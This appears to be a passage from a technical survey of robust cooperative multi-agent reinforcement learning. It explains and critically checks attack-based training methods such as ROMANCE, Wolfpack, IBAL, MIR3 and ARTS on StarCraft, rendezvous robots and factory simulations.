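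- $L_{opt}(\phi_j)$ trains attacker $j$, whose network has parameters $\phi_j$. It is the squared difference between $\bar Q$ and a target: the team's reversed reward plus $\gamma\lambda \log \mathbb E_{i' \sim p_{ref}}\big[\exp(\bar Q(s',k',i')/\lambda)\big]$, a softened maximum over the attacker's next choices.
- $L_{div}$ rewards variety. It is the average KL divergence between each attacker's choices and the population's average choice. For two attackers, it is zero if they behave identically and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they always pick different victims. The average covers only states in which some attacker strikes, so attackers can't score well by differing where it makes no difference.

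A population can still drift, and the team may forget how to handle earlier attackers. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive, which it updates in each generation:

1. It scores every attacker in the archive by the discounted sum of reversed rewards that it earns against the current team.
2. It selects $n_p$ attackers, favouring high scores, and trains them further with $L_{adv}$ while the team stays fixed.
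3. It compares each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, it adds the new one. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random.
4. If the archive is too large, it deletes the oldest attacker.

The team then trains against attackers selected from the archive.

Yuan and colleagues tested their ROMANCE teams against attackers from separate runs of the same procedure, so the attackers were new to the teams but of the same kind they had trained against. On 2s3z, the ROMANCE team had trained with eight attacks per game. It won 81.6% of its games under eight attacks, compared with 26.7% for ordinary QMIX, and 41.5% under 14 attacks, compared with 2.8%. Without an attack, ROMANCE won 97.9% of games on 2s3z, compared with 92.8% for ordinary QMIX, but 94.3% on 8m, compared with 98.2%.

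On MMM, when the attacker drew a marauder away, the ordinary team attacked without it, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for it to return. Variety in the population also seems to improve robustness, which fell on a map with three stalkers when Yuan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 or 0.01.

These attackers differ in which agents they target and when, but they all use the same forced-action rule and have the same objective. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) models a continuous range of adversaries with different objectives. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the action rule. Its "switcher" learns which agent to make fail and when, as in ROMANCE, but a separate adversary controls the faulty behaviour, which may be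 random or as harmful as possible.

### Wolfpack: one agent, then its helpers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that attacks on one agent at a time are too easy to counter because the other agents can learn to help. Their Wolfpack attack first targets one randomly chosen agent, then the teammates most likely to respond. It makes all of them take the actions with the lowest team value.

To choose the helpers, the attacker first calculates how much the initial attack on agent $i$ lowers the team value:

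$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \boldsymbol a) - Q_{tot}(s, \hat{\boldsymbol a}) .$$

It then asks how one learning step to make up this loss would change each teammate's values, where $\alpha_{lr}$ is the learning rate:

$$\tilde Q^j = Q^j - \alpha_{lr} \frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q^j} \quad \text{for } j \ne i .$$

A softmax function turns the values before and after this step into action probabilities. The attacker picks the $m$ teammates whose probabilities change most, measured by KL divergence, and attacks them over the next three steps.

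The program can't be computing exactly this formula. VDN's team value is a sum, so each teammate's value appears in both terms of $\Delta Q_{tot}$ and cancels. No agent's values would change, and the attacker would have no basis for choosing. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues report results with VDN, so the program presumably takes the gradient of the second term alone. In that case, the step raises the value of the action each teammate has already chosen.

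Suppose it raises that value by 0.5 for two teammates with two options each. A medivac values its options at 2.0 and 1.9, and a marine values its own at 5 and 1. The KL divergence is about 0.031 for the medivac and 0.002 for the marine, so the attacker picks the medivac. The rule favours agents whose options had nearly equal values. The divergence is only an indirect sign of which teammate would come to help, since the attacker never simulates the teammates' responses.

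A planner decides when to start. A transformer, a neural network for sequences, learns from stored games to predict the states and observations that will follow. From these predictions, the attacker estimates the total drop in team value, $\hat\Delta_l$, over the four steps of an attack starting at time $l$. It compares starting now with starting at any of the next 19 steps, and attacks now with probability

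$$\frac{\exp(\hat\Delta_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\hat\Delta_l / T)} .$$

If all 20 starting times are rated equally, the probability of starting the attack now is 5%. If starting now is rated one point higher than every other time, the probability rises to 28% at the paper's setting of $T = 0.5$. A second network learns to predict the drops in estimated value directly, which avoids repeating the full calculation during tests.

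Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL (WALL) trains a team under this attack. The table shows win rates in percent for teams built on QMIX, averaged over five training runs. The six maps are 3m, 2s3z, 8m, MMM and two others with stalkers and zealots.

| Attack in the test | QMIX, six maps | WALL, six maps | QMIX, 8m | WALL, 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 99.4 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Random actions | 78.6 | 95.9 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
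| ROMANCE's attackers | 69.6 | 93.6 | 71.2 | 95.8 |
| Wolfpack | 39.4 | 93.4 | 11.4 | 83.6 |

WALL helped against all three attacks, including the two it had not trained against, and did not reduce the average win rate without an attack. The results were similar with VDN and QPLEX. WALL raised the average win rate under Wolfpack from 44.1% to 91.0% with VDN and from 33.1% to 92.6% with QPLEX.

Wolfpack is strong partly because it changes more actions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues let every attack target the same number of steps, but did not equalize the number of changed actions, so on 8m a ROMANCE attacker can change four actions and Wolfpack can change ten. Both can change the same number on the two maps where Wolfpack has only one helper to attack. On one of these, 3m, Wolfpack still did more harm to ordinary QMIX, lowering its win rate to 31.0%, compared with 66.5% under ROMANCE's attackers.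 On the other, which has three stalkers against three zealots, Wolfpack did less harm, with QMIX winning 84.4% of games under Wolfpack and 72.4% under ROMANCE's attackers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran ablations on 8m and MMM, replacing one component at a time. The attack did less harm to ordinary QMIX when it targeted the teammates nearest to the first victim instead of using the KL rule, and also when its timing was random. WALL teams trained against either altered attack were less robust to the full Wolfpack attack, though that comparison favours teams that trained against the full version. Choosing the first victim for the largest drop in team value sometimes made the attack slightly stronger, but choosing at random generally trained better teams, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of situations.

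Training against more severe attacks did not always make teams more robust. On 8m, robustness was highest with three helpers under attack and fell with four, because the team could no longer learn a useful response. Too many attacks per game or too many steps per attack also reduced robustness.

### Poor estimates for poor actions

All of these action attacks depend on QMIX's value estimates for actions the team rarely takes. Once exploration has fallen to 5%, a marine with 13 usable actions tries each poor action about once in 260 steps. Ordinary training also does little to correct errors in these estimates. The training target uses the value of the best next action, so a poor action's estimate can be wrong without affecting play, as long as it stays below the best action's.

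Suppose the true team values in the marine example are 16 for shoot, 12 for stop and 5 for retreat. The team plays perfectly, because shoot is still best. But the attacker makes the marine stop, which lowers the team's value by 4, whereas retreating would have lowered it by 11. Choosing between the two at random would lower it by 7.5 on average, which is more than the supposedly worst action does. Wolfpack's planner can make this worse, because searching for the largest predicted drop favours moments when the drop is overestimated.

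Training under attack doesn't correct the ranking either. The program stores the intended action, so when an attacker forces an agent to stop instead of shoot, the team learns how much shooting is worth under attack and nothing about the value of stopping.

QMIX's monotonic rule causes another error when the attacker targets several agents at once. In the matching game, the team gets 8 if both agents choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ, so the agents intend to choose B. Once QMIX has learned to value B above A, it cannot rate the pair of As above a mismatch, so the attacker switches both agents to A. The team then gets 2, when it would have got only 1 if the attacker had switched just one agent.

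The experiments suggest that such errors matter in some settings. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' tests on 8m, ROMANCE's attackers did less harm to ordinary teams than random actions did. The teams' win rates under ROMANCE's attackers and random actions were 71.2% and 69.0% with QMIX, 59.5% and 52.5% with VDN, and 58.5% and 40.0% with QPLEX. The QMIX difference is well within the variation between training runs, and on average over the six maps ROMANCE's attackers did more harm than random actions with all three methods. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests on 8m, ROMANCE's attackers also did clearly more harm to QMIX teams, which won 42.7% of games under them and 66.2% under random actions.

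Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when single robots received false observations. An attack guided by a learned value function harmed a two-legged walker and the cheetah-like runner less than random noise did. The walker and the hopper trained against this attack also scored lower under their worst attack than robots with no defence.

A learned attacker can avoid some of these errors because it is trained on the rewards that actually follow. ROMANCE learns which agent to attack and when, so it can learn to avoid attacks where the forced action turns out to be harmless. But it can't replace stop with retreat, because the forced action still comes from the team's value estimates. Yuan and colleagues leave a better rule for choosing the forced action to future work.

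## Attackers that cut the dependence between agents

An attack that forces the lowest-valued action depends on QMIX's value estimates, which can be badly wrong for actions the team rarely takes. The interaction-breaking attack of Lee and colleagues uses no value estimates. It divides the team into two groups and tries to remove the statistical dependence between them by hiding the groups from each other and making some agents act in ways unrelated to what the other group is doing. On 8m, the attack cut the win rate of ordinary QMIX from 92.8% to 7.3%. Lee and colleagues call training against this attack interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL).

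### Information shared by two marines

Suppose two marines each shoot either the left or the right enemy, and each picks left half the time. The first marine's choice $X$ then has an entropy $H(X)$ of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If the second marine's choice $Y$ matches it 90.5% of the time, learning $Y$ lowers the uncertainty about $X$ to 0.45 bits. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is this reduction of 0.55 bits.

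Conditional mutual information is the reduction that remains when a third variable $Z$ is already known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z) .$$

Let $Z$ be the weaker of the two enemies, and suppose each marine independently shoots it 95% of the time. They then shoot the same enemy in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of cases, as before. But once $Z$ is known, $Y$ gives no further information about $X$, so $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is zero. These marines focus their fire because both respond to which enemy is weaker, without responding to each other.

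### Two routes for influence

Call the groups $G_1$ and $G_2$. Write $\boldsymbol a_1$ and $\boldsymbol a_2$ for their actions, $\boldsymbol o_1'$ for what $G_1$ observes next, and $\boldsymbol\tau$ for the joint history. Lee and colleagues measure the influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ as the information that $\boldsymbol a_2$ shares with $\boldsymbol a_1$ and $\boldsymbol o_1'$ once $\boldsymbol\tau$ is known. The chain rule for mutual information splits this exactly into two parts:

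$$I(\boldsymbol o_1', \boldsymbol a_1; \boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol\tau) = \underbrace{I(\boldsymbol o_1'; \boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol a_1, \boldsymbol\tau)}_{\text{through observations}} + \underbrace{I(\boldsymbol a_1; \boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol\tau)}_{\text{through actions}} .$$

The observation part is large when $G_2$'s actions change what $G_1$ sees next, for example when marines step into or out of view. The action part is large when the groups' simultaneous choices are correlated.

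As defined, though, both parts are close to zero for these teams. Agents that act separately choose independently once the joint history is known, just as the two marines did once $Z$ was known. The action part is therefore exactly zero unless the agents share a source of randomness. The observation part is also zero when QMIX agents always take their highest-valued actions, because the history then determines what $G_2$ does and the observations add no information about it. Exploration adds a little uncertainty: a marine that picks at random among 13 actions 5% of the time leaves 0.44 bits per step. The quantity the attack minimises in practice therefore depends on how the program estimates the two parts.

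### Hiding the other group

The observation attacker sets $L$ inputs to zero for each agent $i$ in $G_1$. This can't increase the information they carry, because no processing of a variable can add information about another (the data-processing inequality). Finding the best set of inputs by trial is out of the question, since there are about $6 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 35 of a marine's 80 inputs. Lee and colleagues instead give each input $d$ of agent $i$ its own score,

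$$w_d^i = \sum_{j \in G_2} I(o_d^i; a^j \mid a^i, \boldsymbol\tau) ,$$

where $o_d^i$ is the input's next value, and zero the $L$ inputs with the highest scores. The program can estimate a term for every combination of agent, input and teammate, 4,480 in all on 8m, and reuse them for any division of the team.

With one marine in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, they set $L$ to 35, the number of inputs that describe the seven teammates. Those inputs received the highest scores. A designer who knew the observation's layout could have written the same mask by hand, so the scores are most useful when the layout is unknown or when inputs reveal teammates indirectly.

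The formal definition masks only $G_1$, but in training the program masks both groups, so neither can see the other. Some information still gets through. For example, a marine that sees an enemy losing health faster than its own shots would cause has evidence that someone else is shooting.

### The least informative action

The action attacker strikes with a probability that rises during training. It replaces $G_1$'s actions with those that have the least mutual information with $G_2$'s intended actions. Mutual information is an average over all actions, so strictly speaking a single action doesn't have any. But each action does have a KL divergence,

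$$D_{KL}\big(p(\boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol a_1, \boldsymbol\tau)\,\|\, p(\boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol\tau)\big) ,$$

and the average of this over $G_1$'s actions is the mutual information. (The paper's appendix leaves out the average.) The divergence is zero if knowing the action does not change the prediction of what $G_2$ will do.

Suppose the estimates for an attacked marine and one partner are as follows. The partner shoots left half the time overall.

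| Marine's action | How often it takes it | Chance that the partner shoots left | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot left | 40% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Shoot right | 40% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Retreat | 20% | 50% | 0 |

The attacker makes the marine retreat. In games, Lee and colleagues also saw the attack make marines on 8m and the medivac on MMM retreat. Attacks that minimise value often made units move back and forth instead, which the researchers attributed to QMIX's unreliable estimates for poor actions.

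The score does not measure harm, because if the partner behaves the same way whatever the marine does, every action scores zero, including the best one. The attack hurts StarCraft teams because their useful actions tend to be coordinated, and it might do little in a task where useful actions are not coordinated.

Under the definition, the attacker should compare all joint actions of $G_1$, of which there are 28,561 for four marines with 13 actions each. The program instead goes through the attacked agents one at a time and tries each one's available actions, which takes at most 52 evaluations.

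### What the estimators measure

For the observation scores, Lee and colleagues use a method from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(X;Y) = \mathbb E_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb E_{p(x)}\mathbb E_{p(y)}[\log p(y \mid x)] .$$

The first term is high if $x$ predicts the $y$ that occurred with it, and the second is high if $x$ predicts a separately drawn $y$ just as well. Cheng and colleagues prove that the difference between the terms is never below the true mutual information. The gap between this difference and the mutual information is the average over $y$ of $\log p(y) - \mathbb E_{p(x)}[\log p(y \mid x)]$. It can't be negative because $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y \mid x)$ over $x$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

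The bound can be loose. It gives 1.32 bits for the two marines that agree 90.5% of the time, although neither marine's choice contains more than one bit. This need not matter if an attacker uses the bound only to rank inputs and the ranking is correct.

A larger problem is that $p(y \mid x)$ is unknown in real tasks, so a neural network $q$ has to approximate it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. It remains one if the joint distribution that $q$ implies is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the real pairs as to independently drawn pairs. A network that always gives left and right equal odds yields an estimate of zero for the marines, below the true 0.55 bits. A low estimate can therefore mean either that an input is uninformative or that the network approximates $p(y \mid x)$ poorly.

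Lee and colleagues' network predicts an agent's next observation from its own action, one teammate's action and the history. The program then swaps the teammate's action for one from another moment and measures how much worse the prediction gets. Suppose one entry in the observation is the teammate's horizontal position, and its true value is 0.3. The network predicts 0.3 from the real action and 0.1 from the swapped one, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The entry's score is then $0.2^2 / (2 \times 0.1^2) = 2$ in natural-log units, or 2.9 bits. An entry that the network predicts equally well with either action scores zero.

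The program draws the replacement from actions taken at other moments, so its score measures how much the observation would change if the teammate did something else. A strict estimate of conditional mutual information would instead draw from the actions the teammate might have taken after the same history. A teammate that isn't exploring would have taken only one, so the strict estimate would be zero. The program's score is arguably a better guide to what to hide. With an exact prediction model, it is an upper bound on the conditional mutual information, though it can be far higher.

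A second network supplies the action scores by predicting $G_2$'s actions from $G_1$'s actions and the history. The same network works for every partition because the program replaces the actions to be predicted with zeros in the input. If the network extracted everything relevant from the history, $G_1$'s actions would not improve its predictions and every action would score zero. The scores differ because it misses some of that information. For example, if it fails to infer which enemy is weaker, one marine's target helps it predict another's. The attacker then disrupts coordination that comes from shared facts. That coordination is sensible to attack, but a more accurate network could make the attack weaker.

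Computing the estimates takes much less time than training an attacker by reinforcement learning. IBAL took an average of 55.7 hours to train across four maps, compared with 47.3 for ordinary QMIX and about 100 each for ROMANCE and WALL.

### A faulty step in Lemma 4.3

Lee and colleagues justify scoring inputs separately with their Lemma 4.3. With $D^i$ for the inputs masked for agent $i$ and $w_d^i$ for the score of input $d$, it bounds the observation part after masking:

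$$I(\hat{\boldsymbol o}_1'; \boldsymbol a_2 \mid \boldsymbol a_1, \boldsymbol\tau) \le \sum_{i \in G_1} \sum_{d \notin D^i} w_d^i + \mathcal R(G_1;G_2) .$$

If the leftover term $\mathcal R$ is negligible, masking the highest-scoring inputs gives the lowest bound.

The proof first expands the left-hand side into terms for single inputs and single teammates, and collects everything else in $\mathcal R$. These terms are conditioned on the actions of the whole group $G_1$. The proof then conditions them on agent $i$'s action alone, on the grounds that extra conditioning never raises mutual information.

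The exclusive-or of two bits is a counterexample to this. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coins, and let $Z$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. $X$ alone carries no information about $Y$, but $X$ and $Z$ together determine $Y$. Conditioning on $Z$ therefore raises the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ from 0 to 1 bit.

The same thing happens in an ordinary fight. Suppose marine $k$ in $G_1$ and marine $j$ in $G_2$ each shoot an enemy with probability one half, and marine $i$ in $G_1$ sees only how much health the enemy loses. Marine $i$ can tell what $j$ did if both or neither of them shot, but not if only one did, so the observation carries half a bit about $j$'s action. If $k$'s action is also known, the observation carries a full bit. The input's score uses the half-bit figure.

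The step is harmless when $G_1$ has only one member, because the group's actions are then agent $i$'s own. It matters on the three largest of Lee and colleagues' six StarCraft maps, including 8m and MMM, where $G_1$ may have up to four members.

Another appendix defines $\mathcal R$ differently, as the difference between the group's mutual information and the sum of the single-input terms. This makes the lemma true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on $\mathcal R$ being small. Lee and colleagues found that $\mathcal R$ stayed close to zero on 3m and on a map with three stalkers against three zealots. But both teams have only three agents, and $G_1$ may contain at most half the team, so $G_1$ had only one member. The measurements therefore don't cover the larger groups for which the original proof fails.

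The effect of a large leftover also depends on its cause. If two inputs carry the same information about a teammate, both score highly and the attacker masks both, which at worst wastes some of its budget. But the attacker may leave both inputs visible if they reveal the teammate's action only in combination, because each then scores zero.

Training against the attack is still sound, because a team can learn in the environment created by any fixed attacker, however the attacker chooses its inputs. But the lemma does not show that this attacker hides as much as its budget allows, and experiments have to justify its scoring rule.

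### Zeros, noise and misleading signals

Lee and colleagues tried three ways of altering the selected inputs during training. The table gives win rates with standard deviations.

| Alteration | 8m | MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 7.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1% ± 13.3 | 71.9% ± 22.1 |
| FGSM | 38.5% ± 7.4 | 77.6% ± 3.6 |

The paper describes these as tests with one agent disabled. But the figures for zeroing are the same as IBAL's win rates under its own interaction-breaking attack, whereas IBAL's full results for the disabled-agent test are 87.0% on 8m and 92.7% on MMM. If the table shows results under the interaction-breaking attack, the comparison is biased towards zeroing, because that attack would also have set inputs to zero. The difference between zeroing and noise is within the spread of the noise results on both maps. Only the gap between zeroing and FGSM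 on 8m is large enough to leave little doubt, at least for the test that was run.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that noisy or misleading inputs still carry information about the other group. The amount can be substantial. For example, if an input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in their random attack, leaves 1.7 bits of information. Zeros may also be more realistic. The game reports zeros for a teammate who is dead or out of sight, so a team trained with zeros trains on observations it will meet in real battles.

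In a separate disabled-agent test on 8m, removing either the observation attack or the action attack from training lowered the win rate substantially. Masking inputs at random still improved on ordinary QMIX, but less than masking by score did, so choosing which inputs to mask accounts for only part of the benefit.

An intermediate budget $L$ worked best. With one agent disabled, the best value was five inputs per member of the other group on 8m and eight on 2s3z. These values equal the number of inputs that describe each teammate on each map. The three extra inputs on 2s3z are one for shields and two for unit type. A smaller budget leaves the other group partly visible, and a larger one starts to hide enemies, which the agents need to see.

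### MIR3: a penalty instead of an attacker

A team can also reduce mutual information without an attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called MIR3 in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*. They point out that many earlier methods encourage cooperation by rewarding agents for increasing mutual information, and that tighter coordination may spread the damage when one agent fails.

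MIR3 trains the team in the ordinary game but changes the reward to

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\boldsymbol h_t; \boldsymbol a_t) ,$$

where $\boldsymbol h_t$ is the joint history, $\boldsymbol a_t$ the joint action and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The penalised quantity differs from both parts of Lee and colleagues' split, since it measures how much the agents' actions depend on everything they have seen and done. An agent that goes left or right according to what its partner just did has 1 bit of it. An agent that always goes left has none, and neither does one that tosses a coin.

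Li, Xu and colleagues interpret the penalty in two ways. First, the agents learn to use only the information they need, so they are less likely to overreact to a partner that misbehaves. Second, the penalty keeps the team close to its usual actions, because $I(\boldsymbol h;\boldsymbol a)$ is the average KL divergence between the team's action probabilities after a given history and its action probabilities overall. In StarCraft, the usual actions are moving towards enemies and shooting them, which is often reasonable even when a partner has failed.

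The program estimates the penalty with CLUB. In the pseudocode, it sums separate estimates of $I(h^i; a^i)$ for each agent, and this sum is an upper bound on $I(\boldsymbol h;\boldsymbol a)$ when agents act separately. The text also describes a substitute that takes less computation, the mutual information between the joint action and the full state. This is a lower bound on $I(\boldsymbol h;\boldsymbol a)$, because agents choose their actions from their histories and the state therefore holds no information about those actions beyond what the histories hold. The text calls it an upper bound on the grounds that the state contains more than the agents' histories. The substitute can therefore miss dependence that the penalty should cover.

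### What the MIR3 bound establishes

Li, Xu and colleagues want high reward in the ordinary game and also under the worst attack on each possible set of compromised agents, averaged over those sets. Their objective $J(\boldsymbol\pi)$ adds the two together, with a bonus for the entropy of the policy in each. Their Proposition 1 gives a lower bound that uses only ordinary games:

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb E\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(\boldsymbol h_t; \boldsymbol a_t)\big] .$$

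The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker's goal is the reverse of the defenders', so the proof sets the log-probability of each attacker action to minus that of the same action under the defender's policy, plus a constant.
2. It assumes that attacks, taken together, make every history equally likely. This is the uniform coverage assumption.
3. The remaining entropy terms combine into $-I(\boldsymbol h_t;\boldsymbol a_t)$.

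The term treated as constant in the first step changes from one situation to the next. It is $\log 0.09$ if a defender chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and $\log 0.25$ if the defender chooses evenly. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that uniform coverage may not hold in practice, and that their tests with one or two adversaries violate it. An earlier preprint of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) also notes that the bound can be loose.

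For StarCraft, the bound holds for a much simpler reason. Neither the rewards nor the entropy of a choice among discrete actions can be negative, so the attacked part of $J$ is at least zero and $J$ is at least as large as the ordinary reward. Subtracting a penalty only lowers the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every $\lambda$ but is tightest at $\lambda = 0$, where there is no penalty. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that reducing mutual information makes a team more robust, and the evidence for MIR3 has to come from its experiments.

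### Ten robots that have to meet

Those experiments are demanding because every method faces an adaptive attack. Li, Xu and colleagues freeze each trained team and then train a new attacker against it. On StarCraft maps they give the team an extra unit, for example four marines against three, because a team that loses control of one member could not otherwise win. MIR3 withstood one adversary better than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and other robust methods on six such maps, and the preprint reports the same result with two adversaries.

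The weight $\lambda$ has to be tuned carefully. With four marines against three, values up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ made the team more robust and slightly improved its ordinary performance. Higher values made both collapse, because the penalty also discourages useful reactions, such as turning to face an enemy.

The robot experiment uses a task called rendezvous, in which ten robots start at random places and have to gather. In simulation, robots trained ordinarily with MADDPG formed a tight group and then waited for stragglers. This works if every robot cooperates, but if one is an adversary that stays away, the others wait forever. The robots trained with MIR3 chased the adversary as a group, although they had never encountered one in training.

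The researchers transferred the simulated policies directly to ten small e-puck2 robots in an arena two metres square. The average reward with MIR3 was 14.29% higher than with the best competing method. Several robots trained with ordinary MADDPG malfunctioned, and the group failed to gather. The adversary still misled one or more robots under the other robust methods. The MIR3 robots gathered without being drawn away, but they did not repeat the chase. Real robots collide, slip and misread their sensors, so this result reflects robustness to both an adversary and changed physics.

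MIR3 also added little training time, about 17% per epoch for QMIX in StarCraft and 3% for MADDPG in rendezvous. According to the preprint, however, training against explicit worst-case attackers may work better when there are only a few threats to prepare for.

### Why both methods can help

IBAL and MIR3 both make a team rely less on its members behaving as they did in ordinary training. IBAL has the agents play many games in which part of the team is hidden or acts without regard to the rest, though they can still use information about their partners whenever it is available. MIR3 instead applies a small penalty to all use of information, so agents keep only the reactions that earn enough reward to outweigh it. *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration* (Wang, Ye and Lu, 2023) similarly uses a mutual-information term in the reward to keep policies from relying too heavily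 on team information, so that they still work when the team's composition changes.

No direct comparison shows which approach is better. Lee and colleagues did not test MIR3, and Li, Xu and colleagues did not test ROMANCE or WALL. ERNIE is the only robust method that both groups compared with their own, but they used different maps and attackers.

MIR3 cannot prevent the failure in the joint-or-solo game, where an agent trained with a reliable partner plays joint and gets no reward once an attacker overrides that partner. The agent's action never depends on its history, so it incurs no penalty, and joint is the best choice in training at every $\lambda$. To learn solo, the agent has to train with a partner that sometimes fails. In rendezvous, by contrast, the problem was that robots responded too readily to one another, and a penalty on such responses can correct that without any failures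 in training.

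## Dividing the team at random during training

Agents learn to cope with failing partners by training with partners that fail. But if the same partner fails in every training game, they learn only to manage without that one. Suppose the ten-round version of joint or solo has a second partner, so that in each round agent 1 can work with partner 2, work with partner 3 or work alone. As before, working with a partner earns 1 if the partner helps and 0 if not, and working alone earns 0.6. In every game, an attacker disables one of the two partners for all ten rounds. If the attacker always disables partner 2 during training, agent 1 learns to choose partner 3 every time and scores the maximum of 10. It never needs to check whether partner 3 is helping, so if partner 3 fails instead after deployment, agent 1 scores 0.

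Now let the attacker pick a partner at random before each game. Always choosing partner 3 then averages 5, which is worse than the 6 from working alone. The best policy is to try one partner and switch to the other if the first round fails. It averages

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 9.5 ,$$

slightly less than agent 1 earned against the predictable attacker, but it earns at least 9 whichever partner fails.

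### The sampling rule

Lee and colleagues draw new groups at the start of each training episode. With $n$ agents and a maximum group size $K \le n/2$, they first draw a size and then a group of that size:

$$k \sim \text{Unif}\{0, 1, \dots, K\}, \qquad G_1 \sim \text{Unif}\{G \subset \mathcal N : |G| = k\}, \qquad G_2 = \mathcal N \setminus G_1 .$$

Neither group can see the other, but the attacker overrides actions only in $G_1$, so at least half the team always carries out the actions it chose. The table shows this for 8m, where $K = 4$. The last column uses an override probability of $1/K$, the lowest the training program allows.

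| Size of $G_1$ | Possible groups | Chance of each group | Attacked agents per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 in 40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 28 | 1 in 140 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 in 280 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 70 | 1 in 350 | 1 |

There are 163 possible first groups. One episode in five has no attack. Each marine is in the first group in 25% of episodes, and in another 55% it is in the second group and must cope with teammates under attack. A given pair of marines makes up the whole first group in one episode in 140, but both are in the first group, with or without others, in one episode in 14.

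If the program picked evenly among the 163 groups instead of drawing the size first, 43% of episodes would have four marines under attack and fewer than 1% would have none.

At the minimum probability of $1/K$, the attacker overrides an average of half an agent per step over all episodes, whatever $K$ is, because the average group size is $K/2$. Lee and colleagues describe this probability as attacking one agent on average, which is true only of a group of the maximum size. The attacker also overrides the whole first group at once, so when $K = 4$, a group of four loses all its actions in a quarter of the steps and none in the rest.

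Lee and colleagues' ablations never keep the group fixed, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from redrawing it. The Wolfpack experiments provide some indirect evidence, since choosing the first victim at random generally produced better teams than choosing the most damaging one.

### How large the attacked group can be

Lee and colleagues varied $K$ on 2s3z and 8m and tested each team with one unit disabled. With no attack ($K = 0$), the team did as well as ordinary QMIX. Larger values generally made teams more robust, up to a point. On 2s3z, $K = 1$ worked best, while on 8m the results were stable up to $K = 4$, the largest value the rule allows.

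The best value of $K$ seems to depend on the task as well as team size. On the five-unit maps of SMACv2, Lee and colleagues also chose $K = 1$, although the rule permits 2. In Level-Based Foraging, they used the maximum the rule permits, which is 2 for five agents, 5 for ten and 7 for fifteen. A likely reason is that foragers have no enemies attacking them. A foraging team that loses two of its five members collects less food, whereas three soldiers facing five enemies will usually lose the battle.

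Attacking a large group of agents can stop learning because the remaining agents no longer affect the result much. Suppose a good tactic raises the chance of winning from 20% to 60% when one unit is useless, but only from 0 to 1% when two are. With 200 points for a win, the tactic adds 80 points to the expected score in the first case and 2 in the second. A difference of 2 points is hard to detect among games whose scores vary widely for other reasons. A larger $K$ also leaves less practice at the ordinary game, since only one episode in $K+1$ is free of attack.

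### Turning teammates into opponents

Two earlier methods also chose the failing agents at random, but replaced them with trained opponents. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS). Each agent has two policies, a protagonist that tries to raise the team's reward and an antagonist that tries to lower it. In each episode, a fixed share of the agents, chosen at random, use their antagonist policies, and the rest use their protagonist ones. Both sides learn at the same time.

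Dividing the team at random keeps the number of policies manageable. If four of eight agents are antagonists, each protagonist can face 35 different sets of them. Training a separate opposing team for every set would take a lot of computation, but ARTS needs only 16 policies because each antagonist learns to work with whichever other antagonists the program draws.

Phan and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory. Four or eight agents travel along conveyor belts to the machines that process their tasks, then leave through an exit. Most places have room for only one agent, so an antagonist can do harm just by standing in the way. The score is the share of protagonists that finish their tasks and leave.

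Teams trained without antagonists never had more than half of their protagonists finish in tests where at least three quarters of the agents were antagonists. QMIX teams trained with 75% antagonists were much more resilient in these tests, but fewer of their protagonists finished with ordinary cooperative partners. The protagonists could not tell the two kinds of partner apart and learned to avoid all of them.

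Training a single protagonist against antagonists in every other position worked badly. Completion rates rose quickly in the first 1,000 episodes, fell sharply after 3,000, and were poor in all final tests. The antagonists from this training were still useful for testing other teams. In the four-agent factory, those trained with QMIX stopped 67% of protagonists from finishing, more than any other set of antagonists.

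A fixed ratio of antagonists has to suit the number of failures the team will meet, which the designer may not know. RADAR, described in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), therefore varies the ratio, drawing a new value between 0 and 1 for each block of ten episodes. It redraws which agents are antagonists for every episode. It updates the protagonists after one block and the antagonists after the next.

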